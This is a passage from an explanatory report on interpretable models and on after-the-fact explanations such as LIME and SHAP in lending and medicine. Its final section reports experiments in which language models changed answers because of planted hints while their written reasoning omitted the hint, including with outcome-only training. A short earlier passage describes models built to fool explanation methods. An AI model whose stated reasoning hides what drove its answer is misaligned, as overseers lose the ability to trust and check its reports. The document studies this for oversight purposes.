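Here yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. The first part grows as the predictions get worse, and the second adds λ for every line on the card. Rudin prints a five-line card that RiskSLIM produced to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It assigns up to two points for the number of earlier arrests, one for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts one for being 40 or over. A score of 0 means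 a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that the computer tries in order. The CORELS program searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On records from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. The search took less than a minute because the program can prove that most possible lists cannot be the best, so it skips them.

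*Additive models* allow more detail. They have the form

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

where b is a baseline and each f is a curve for one input, of whatever shape fits the data. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total is the logarithm of the odds. Since the effects simply add, a person can read the curves one at a time. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat at about −0.25 up to 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and levels off at about 0.35 from 85. The difference of 0.6 means that, other inputs being equal, the oldest patients have about 1.8 times the odds of dying of the youngest.

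The program can add terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, each shown as a coloured grid. It first fits a curve for each input, then looks for pairs that explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, is a widely used version of this kind of model that builds its curves from many small decision trees.

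However, additive models can become too large for people to read in full. One that Caruana and colleagues fitted to hospital readmissions has 4,456 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes for a given patient, which makes a single prediction readable. A competent person could check any one term, but it is doubtful that anyone would check them all.

### The pneumonia study

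In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. They measured accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

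Another method in the study produced readable rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. In the records, patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A system that used the rule to send these patients home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

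The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received intensive care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home, and nobody would have noticed. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which also contained the asthma error, but they could fix it there by changing one weight.

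In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, training on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and testing on 100,823 from 2013.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
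| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and boosted trees each combine more decision trees than a person can follow. The additive model with pairwise terms was more accurate than both on pneumonia and about as accurate as boosted trees on readmission.

The model also contained the asthma pattern and two similar ones that the 1990s study had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier and more intensive care. An odd shape in the heart-rate curve led the team to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the records had entered every normal rate as zero.

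No one could have found the asthma problem from the AUC, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. The pattern therefore raised the score, and correcting it would probably lower the measured accuracy. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the uncorrected model is right for an insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone is changing that care, much as the shop's manager would be changing the price in March.

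Reading the model exposed the error only because someone also knew that asthma is dangerous. A reader could have missed a false pattern that sounded plausible. Caruana and colleagues propose setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it by hand. Deleting the asthma column and retraining isn't safe, because the effect could move to a related input such as wheezing.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on inspectable models. She objects to the common alternative of keeping a black box and explaining it with a method such as SHAP, because the explanation can misstate what the model computes. Her argument also depends on accuracy, and she calls it a "myth" that inspectable models must be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns.

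In Rudin's own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct faults in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which predicted defaults as well as the black boxes did and won a prize.

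Rudin also compares the three-rule CORELS list with COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, and reports similar error rates in Broward County. As Rudin says, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would apparently be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that three rules can match a strong learned model, but it does show a practical drawback of long forms. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

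The theoretical part of the argument starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Breiman had noticed that a dataset usually has many good models and no single best one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) tries to measure this. For a family of models F and a small tolerance ε, the *Rashomon set* contains every model almost as good as the best:

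R(ε) = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε }

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set should include simple models. If every complex model in F has a simple model within a distance δ of it, then every ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model. The set therefore has at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise makes the set larger. If luck largely determines who falls behind on a loan, for example, a complex model has little extra pattern to fit.

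The argument applies only if the assumption about δ holds. If the outcome depends on a hundred weak signals, no five-line scorecard will be close to the best model. Even if a simple, accurate model exists, people may not be able to find it, and Rudin grants that the search is computationally hard. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rough test. If several very different algorithms score about the same, a simple model that does as well is more likely to exist.

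A large Rashomon set also gives a lender choices. If ten scorecards predict equally well and only some mark people down for moving home, the lender can pick one that doesn't. Rudin considers this an advantage. But it means that an applicant's drivers depend partly on somebody's preference among equally accurate scorecards, and the lender should record that preference.

### Where the argument is weaker

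Scorecards and additive curves are little use for images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a big advantage there and points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. However, a neural network still computes how similar the parts are, so a reader learns that the head resembled a sparrow's head but not what made it similar. Free text poses much the same problem, and services that rank millions of posts have moved away from inspectable models. The social network X, for example, now relies on a learned ranker.

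Inspectable models also take more work to build. Someone has to decide what "readable" means for the task, create meaningful inputs and solve a harder fitting problem. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to make a medical scorecard by hand before turning to RiskSLIM. Rudin argues that for serious decisions, the analyst's time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model. That seems right for bail or surgery, but it is less obvious for decisions about a shop's 5,000 products.

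People can also misinterpret an inspectable model. Caruana and colleagues warn that its clarity makes people tempted to read its curves as showing cause and effect, although the curves change when the model is retrained with inputs added or removed.

Rudin proposes two policies. The first would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an inspectable model performs equally well. The second, milder policy would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate inspectable methods are on the same task. The second looks easier to enforce, and it would produce the figures needed to apply the first.

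### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites early comparisons by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. Both kinds have improved since. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. It rated each method with *Elo*, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91 percent. The error column below gives the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset beat the method in that row.

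| Method | Type | Elo | Best method's error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 919 | 30.6% |

LightGBM's 240-point lead over the EBM means it should win about 80 percent of the time, but the margins are usually much smaller than you might expect from that win rate. Based on the last column, the EBM's error is very roughly 7 percent higher than LightGBM's and 8 percent higher than CatBoost's. The EBM beat every other method on one of the 51 datasets.

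Linear models did much worse, finishing below an untuned random forest, whose score the benchmark fixes at 1000. This counts against Rudin's broader statement that logistic regression often performs about as well as complex methods, although Rudin was describing results after analysts have improved the inputs. Erickson and colleagues used the datasets largely as they found them, and they acknowledge that improving the inputs could change the ranking.

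The strongest competition now comes from pretrained models for tables. These are neural networks trained on many tables in advance, and they predict outcomes in a new table from the examples there, without the usual fitting. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo of 1866 for the model of that name, and *TabAbax* (2026), which compares 99 methods, gives it 1859. The EBM's 1292 should not be subtracted from these figures, because ratings shift as new methods are added. Still, TabPFN-3.5 is about 300 points ahead of TabICLv2, another pretrained model, and a different table in *TabAbax* shows TabICLv2 about level with a tuned CatBoost. The EBM was already behind CatBoost in 2025.

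The pattern holds in lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared the previous version, TabPFN-3, with CatBoost, the strongest of the conventional methods. TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting who defaults, and did better on 6 of 7 datasets for predicting how much the lender loses.

Some researchers are trying to make such networks more readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of a pretrained model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes, with visible weights. The modified model's accuracy averaged 82.87 percent over 55 datasets, against 83.33 percent for the strongest version of the original. A lender could see which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal, but the drivers would stay hidden because the network measures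 similarity using 512 numbers that it computes itself. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a different readable network, which was as accurate as black-box models on some datasets and slightly less accurate than boosted trees on another.

### What decides the size of the gap

Requiring a model to be linear often reduces accuracy more than requiring it to be readable. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested only inspectable methods, on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, linear models were less accurate wherever the relationship curved, while EBMs and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula, did well. If one input was closely related to the outcome, all the methods did about equally well. A lender whose applicants differ mainly in how many payments they have missed will therefore lose little accuracy by using a scorecard.

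The accuracy gap is likely to grow when the outcome depends on many weak signals or on three or more inputs acting together, which an additive model with pairs cannot represent. More data helps a complex model find such patterns. Billa and colleagues found that symbolic regression compared less well with other methods on larger datasets, apparently because it kept choosing formulas that were too short. Searching for a small model can also take more computing time. One program that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary method.

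For yes-or-no outcomes such as loan default, Billa and colleagues found a slight overall advantage for EBMs but could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best, so a lender has to try several on its own records. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one, and measuring the improvement at each step.

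The lender should also test on applicants who came after those in the training data, as Caruana and colleagues did with readmissions. *TabArena* left out datasets that need a split by time and tested on randomly chosen rows, so its ratings don't show how much of a model's lead remains when borrowers change their habits. A lasting lead of 0.01 in AUC may pay for itself across a million loans, but a small lender with 1,000 borrowers could hardly tell it from chance.

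## Can an explanation added afterwards recover the real drivers?

A lender that chooses a black-box model for its accuracy can run a second method on each decision to estimate what drove it. The popular methods often find good candidates for the drivers, but not reliably enough to skip testing them on the model. Even a correct list of drivers doesn't show that the decision was right.

Take an invented model that predicts default from two inputs, the number of payments an applicant has missed and the share of her credit limit that she uses, in tenths:

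risk in percent = (1 + missed payments) × tenths of limit used

Nobody outside the lender can see this formula. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. One applicant has missed two payments and uses four tenths of her limit, so her risk is 3 × 4 = 12 percent and the lender refuses her.

### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It approximates the black box near one case with a weighted sum. The program invents applicants who differ slightly from the real one, runs the model on each, fits a weighted sum to the results and reports the weights. For the refused applicant, it might try these nine combinations:

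| | 3 tenths used | 4 tenths used | 5 tenths used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missed payment | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 2 missed payments | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| 3 missed payments | 12% | 16% | 20% |

If all nine cases count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 12 percent for the applicant and adds 4 percentage points for each further missed payment and 3 for each further tenth of her limit that she uses. The sum only approximates the model. For someone with one missed payment who uses three tenths of their limit, it gives 5 percent, while the model gives 6. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines LIME's local faithfulness as the average squared gap between the sum and the model, which is 0.44 here.

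The weights depend on the user's choice of neighbourhood and units. If the model curves sharply, a wider neighbourhood can produce different weights. If credit use were measured in percentage points of the limit instead of tenths, its weight would be 0.3 and it would look trivial beside missed payments.

### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, compares the applicant with other people. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose it compares the applicant with a borrower who has no missed payments, uses two tenths of the limit and has a risk of 2 percent. SHAP then has to divide the 10-point difference in their risks between the two inputs, missed payments and use of the limit.

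Changing the missed payments first adds 4 points to the risk, raising it from 2 to 6 percent, and changing credit use then adds 6 points. In the opposite order, credit use adds 2 points and missed payments add 8. The Shapley value is a factor's average contribution over both orders, which is 6 points for missed payments and 4 for credit use. In the shop example, the price cut's contribution was also order-dependent, at 150 or 180 units depending on whether it came first. Its Shapley value would be 165 units, and the promotion's would be 215.

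For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The second bracket is the change in average output when input i is added to S. In the first bracket, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those inputs come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is ½.

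The values always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average for the comparison group, but the lender chooses that group. If it compares her with someone who has missed one payment and, like her, uses four tenths of the limit, the explanation attributes all of the 4-point difference to missed payments and none to credit use.

The number of sets doubles with each added input, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a fast exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

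### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. If the applicant had used 33 percent of her credit limit instead of 40, her risk would have been 9.9 percent and the lender would have accepted her. One fewer missed payment would also have been enough, lowering her risk to 8 percent. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the designer weighs a missed payment against a tenth of the limit. A designer who wants to give useful advice will also exclude changes the applicant can't make, such as erasing a missed payment.

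The counterfactual explanation names credit use, while LIME and SHAP both rank missed payments first. None of the three is wrong, because they calculate different things. LIME estimates the effect of small changes, SHAP divides the gap between her and a comparison group among the inputs, and a counterfactual finds changes that would move her across the threshold.

### An input and its exact copy

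Even two versions of Shapley values can disagree about the same model. The lender from the previous section held two income figures for each borrower, one from tax returns (x₁) and one from payslips (x₂), and they always matched. Suppose its model uses only the tax figure, and the score is that figure in thousands of euros. The average borrower scores 40 and an applicant scores 30, so the Shapley values of the two figures must add up to −10.

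The versions differ in how they fill in the inputs outside S. The *interventional* version draws them from the comparison group regardless of the fixed inputs. The *conditional* version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the fixed inputs, which preserves the correlations between inputs.

| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
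| None | 40 | 40 |
| Tax figure | 30 | 30 |
| Payslip figure | 40 | 30 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |

In the third row, the interventional version gives the applicant's payslip figure to people with ordinary tax figures. The model doesn't use payslips, so the average score stays at 40. The conditional version includes only people whose payslip figure is 30. Their tax figure is also 30, so they score 30.

The interventional values are:

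- Tax figure: ½(30 − 40) + ½(30 − 40) = −10
- Payslip figure: ½(40 − 40) + ½(30 − 30) = 0

The conditional values are:

- Tax figure: ½(30 − 40) + ½(30 − 30) = −5
- Payslip figure: ½(30 − 40) + ½(30 − 30) = −5

The interventional version shows which inputs change the score when someone changes them in the model. Those inputs are the drivers, and here the tax figure is the only one. The conditional version shows which inputs carry information about the score, and the two figures carry the same amount. If the second input were ethnicity instead of a payslip figure, a regulator would want to know that scores track it even though the model doesn't use it. But a lender that cited the payslip figure as a reason for refusal would be giving a reason the model had not used.

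The interventional version also has a weakness, because it needs the model's output for people whose payslip and tax figures differ. The lender has never had such a borrower, so the model's output for these people can be an accident of training.

Retraining adds another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are this closely related, and the proof passed the Lean proof checker. With the two income figures, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the tax figure, and the next a model that relies more on the payslip figure. A faithful ranking would then change between runs. To keep it fixed, the lender would have to misdescribe one of the models or decline to say which figure matters more.

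### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who regularly used methods for explaining a model's predictions afterwards. Of these, 21 had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

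The team then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on *gradients*, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had the same word in fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both worked with patches of the image.

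Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. The methods calculate different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that any particular explanation is wrong. But many users evidently don't choose a method according to the question they want answered.

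*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests of how faithful an explanation is can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an applicant has large debts and her file contains the same missed payment twice. The model adds 50 points of risk if it finds at least one record of the missed payment and 40 for the debts, so she has 90. One explanation names the first record of the missed payment, and the other names the debts.

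- The *sufficiency* test keeps only the named input, and a smaller fall in the score is better. With only the first record, the score falls by 40 to 50. With only the debts, it falls by 50 to 40. The record wins.
- The *comprehensiveness* test deletes the named input, and a larger fall is better. Deleting the first record changes nothing, because the second is still there. Deleting the debts lowers the score by 40. The debts win.

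Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting has to justify the choice of test. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons given in rejection letters, and find that the purpose of the letters supports some of the choices in the procedure but does not settle others.

Another proposal, in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. That would spare users some confusion, but the methods could still give the same wrong explanation.

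### Models built to mislead

Someone who wants to hide a model's drivers can exploit LIME and SHAP. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others showing that both methods can be deliberately attacked, including through "fair washing", which makes a biased model look fair.

A dishonest lender could write a program that scores people by neighbourhood when the two income figures match and by income when they differ. LIME changes each input separately, so nearly all its invented applicants would have figures that differ, and the explanation would credit income even though the program would score every real applicant by neighbourhood. An auditor could expose this program by changing only the neighbourhood in real files. A more sophisticated version might also detect unusual combinations of neighbourhood and income, so the auditor should compare the program's outputs with the decisions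 the lender issued.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An explanation added afterwards can mislead even when the model wasn't designed to deceive. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies explanation methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which is commonly used for neural networks.

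Suppose a model scores applicants only on the size of the loan they want. Someone who asks for €12,000 scores 70, and the average is 60, so the loan size must get a contribution of +10. The applicant can't tell from that +10 whether asking for more would raise or lower the score. The model could give €13,000 a score of 75 or 65, and the contribution for €12,000 would still be +10 as long as the average stayed at 60.

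The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any contribution, a sufficiently flexible family of models includes one with both. A person who sees only the contribution therefore can't count on doing better than a coin flip at telling whether raising the input would raise the output. In the worst case, the shares they correctly identify of models whose output rises and of models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which guessing also achieves.

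The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which SHAP gives the right answer. It also covers models that nobody would train, so its practical importance depends on experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, then changed the input to check. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no one could have known in advance when they would.

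Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than the input does, the formula in the paper for the chance of detecting a 1 percent change in output, when one input varies by up to 5 percent, is

1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

where n is the number of random trials. Five trials give a 92 percent chance. The number needed grows quickly if several inputs may act together. For ten inputs, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90 percent. That is often affordable for a lender with its own model, but out of reach for an applicant who has one refusal letter.

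### Tests on credit models

The strongest evidence in favour of these methods comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford. The team built credit models from American credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017, some simple and others with hundreds of inputs. They picked 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10 percent and treated them as rejected. They then tested five technology companies and four open-source tools on identifying four drivers for each rejection, the number that American rejection letters typically give.

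The first test looked for other applicants who closely matched the rejected person on the four named drivers. If those drivers explain the rejection, the model should reject most of these neighbours too. The second test changed the four drivers, usually in the applicant's favour, to see how many people would then be accepted. The table compares LIME with tools that ranked inputs by how far their Shapley values pushed the applicant towards rejection:

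| Drivers chosen by | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Accepted after changes, complex models | Accepted after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On complex models, SHAP was clearly better than LIME, which was only slightly better than chance at finding neighbours whom the model also rejected. On logistic regression, LIME did better in the second test, perhaps because such a model is already close to the weighted sum that LIME fits. Tools that ranked Shapley values by size, ignoring the sign, did much worse on complex models. Such a ranking can list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for rejecting her.

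An input can pass the first test even if it has no effect on the score. In the copied-income example, the payslip figure would pass because everyone who matches the applicant on it gets the same score. The second test would reveal the mistake, since changing the payslip figure would not change the score. SHAP also passed the second test, and its drivers had more effect than the inputs most closely correlated with them. But the effects were small. On complex models, the changes lowered the predicted risk by an average of 4 percentage points, and 87 percent of applicants stayed rejected.

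When two of the better SHAP tools were applied to the same rejection by a complex model, they had only 1.8 of the four drivers in common, on average. The overlap rose to 2.25 when the researchers grouped similar inputs. Complex models may treat mortgage payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate inputs, and tools can easily pick different ones. A lender's explanation is therefore more reliable if it names "late mortgage payments" rather than the 60-day count.

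The companies also had to suggest how each applicant could win approval within a year. For logistic regression, they proposed an average of 8 changes, which would have won approval for 80 percent of applicants. For a complex neural network, they proposed 137 changes, which would have won approval for only 27 percent. Many of the changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

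SHAP can succeed here despite its near-random results in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues because the tests measure different things. Those experiments tested whether SHAP could show which way the output moves when one input changes a little. The neighbour test checks whether it can show what distinguishes a rejected applicant from other people, which is much closer to what SHAP calculates. Someone could reasonably use SHAP to shortlist reasons for a refusal without trusting it to advise the applicant on what to change.

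The researchers didn't know the true drivers, so they could only compare tools with each other and with random or correlated inputs. They also point out that their models were tested and revised less than the models lenders use. No later study seems to have used real credit files on this scale. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) describes a smaller benchmark that includes artificial data, and no method was best under all conditions.

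### Whether the decision was wrong

A rejected applicant may care less about what drove the decision than about whether she can get it reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations can't give her sufficient grounds for a reversal. They call a decision *epistemically correct* if it applies the lender's own threshold to the true probability of repayment for someone with her characteristics. They then ask what follows if an explanation conflicts with her intuition about what that probability should depend on, and her intuition is right.

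Suppose she learns that an almost identical person would have been accepted, and that they both deserve the same decision. One of the decisions must then be wrong, but it could be the other person's acceptance. Or suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which seems absurd to her. If she is right and LIME's approximation is close enough, the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere near her case. But most models are wrong somewhere, and the probabilities may still be right for her. The paper proves such results for counterfactuals, LIME and *anchors*, which are rules under which similar people almost always get the same decision. It doesn't prove one for SHAP, though it argues in a footnote that a related Shapley method is even less suitable because it relies on cases far from the applicant's.

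They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- **Wrong data.** If one of the applicant's two missed payments belongs to someone else, her risk is 2 × 4 = 8 percent and the lender should accept her. She needs to see the data and rerun the model with the correction.
- **Equally good models that disagree.** If 30 of 100 equally good models would accept her, and the lender had no better reason to choose the one it used, there is at least about a 30 percent chance that the refusal was epistemically incorrect.
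- **Evidence the model never considered.** A student accused of cheating could produce dated drafts of her essay. In lending, she would have to persuade a person that the new evidence matters, because the model has no input for it.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also finds that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. It proposes letting people test their own changes on the model a limited number of times, which would have helped with the wrongly recorded payment. The limit matters to lenders because unlimited testing could let outsiders copy the model or learn to game it.

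Freiesleben and colleagues address only mistaken predictions. They deliberately set aside ethical objections, such as those of the SCHUFA customers who lost points for moving home.

### Where these methods are useful

After-the-fact explanations work well for debugging, because a developer can check a suspicious result and loses little if it is a false alarm. In the pneumonia study of the 1990s, a list of inputs that seemed to lower the risk of death might have led the researchers to the false patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain. They would still have needed a doctor to recognise these as errors, and could not have assumed the list was complete.

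A lender can use explanations to decide where to check a model against a known policy, then test the model directly. Suppose the policy is that an extra missed payment must never lower someone's predicted risk. If SHAP gives missed payments a favourable value for some applicants, the lender can add a missed payment to their files and rerun the model. If the predicted risk falls for even one applicant, the model has breached the policy. If it never falls, the lender knows only that the model complied in the cases tested.

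Testing a model cannot prove what causes an outcome in the world. The shop's price model wrongly attributed the effect of December to a price cut. SHAP would attribute all the extra sales to the price, and rerunning the model at full price would appear to confirm this.

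## Can a language model's stated reasons serve as the record?

The reasons a language model gives with its recommendation are worth keeping as evidence, but they can't serve as the record of what drove the recommendation, because experiments keep finding influences that they leave out. They therefore don't make methods like SHAP unnecessary. A firm gets a more reliable record if the model drafts a calculation and ordinary software runs it, though nobody can tell directly why the model drafted that calculation and not another.

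### How a model comes to print reasons

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This loop produces both the recommendations and the stated reasons.

Suppose the shop's manager gives a model her sales records, the promotion plan and some emails, and asks how much to order. Call everything she supplied x, the reasons r and the order a. If the model writes its reasons first, the probability of a given set of reasons and order is

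P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

The last term contains both x and r. The reasons can affect the order quantity because the network reads them before it generates that number. But it also reads the emails directly, and nothing makes it rely only on the reasons it has written. A supplier's email urging a large order could raise the quantity without appearing in the reasons.

If the model prints the order first, the formula becomes P(a | x) · P(r | x, a). The reasons can't have affected the order because the model printed them afterwards. It generates text that is likely to follow the order, and plausible business reasons are likely to follow almost any order.

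Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. The manager could likewise change "the price cut adds 15 percent" to "5 percent" and let the model continue. If the model still gives 1,080 without correcting the edited line, that line probably wasn't a driver.

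Training can also make a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, a less accurate account of what determines the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Developers often reward answers that look good to people. Because the same network weights may produce both the reasoning and the answer, rewarding answers this way could make the reasoning look better too, even if nobody scores it.

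### Three things a firm could store

The shop could keep the *visible reasoning*, the text the model wrote before the order. It could ask the model for a *justification* months later, when an auditor wants one. It could also keep the *retrieved sources*, the documents that software fetched and gave to the model.

The visible reasoning was written before the order and could have affected it, unlike a justification written later. The model writes that justification from the transcript, much as it would justify an order somebody else had placed. If the supplier has since replaced the model, a different network writes it. The arguments may still be good, and the auditor can check them against the facts. Like LIME and SHAP, the justification is an after-the-fact explanation, but unlike them it doesn't involve running the original model on other inputs.

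The retrieved sources narrow the search for drivers by showing what information the model had, but they don't show which sources affected the order.

### Planted hints

Researchers test how complete a model's visible reasoning is by planting an influence. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. According to Young, they attributed a suggested answer to a supposed expert, or used worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the cause.

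In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mention a hint that changed their answer. The company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate completeness. Further training that rewarded only results made models use hints more in some settings, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

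Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times when given one of five kinds of hint that consisted of added text. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, with no clear relation to model size.

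| Hint | Changed answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
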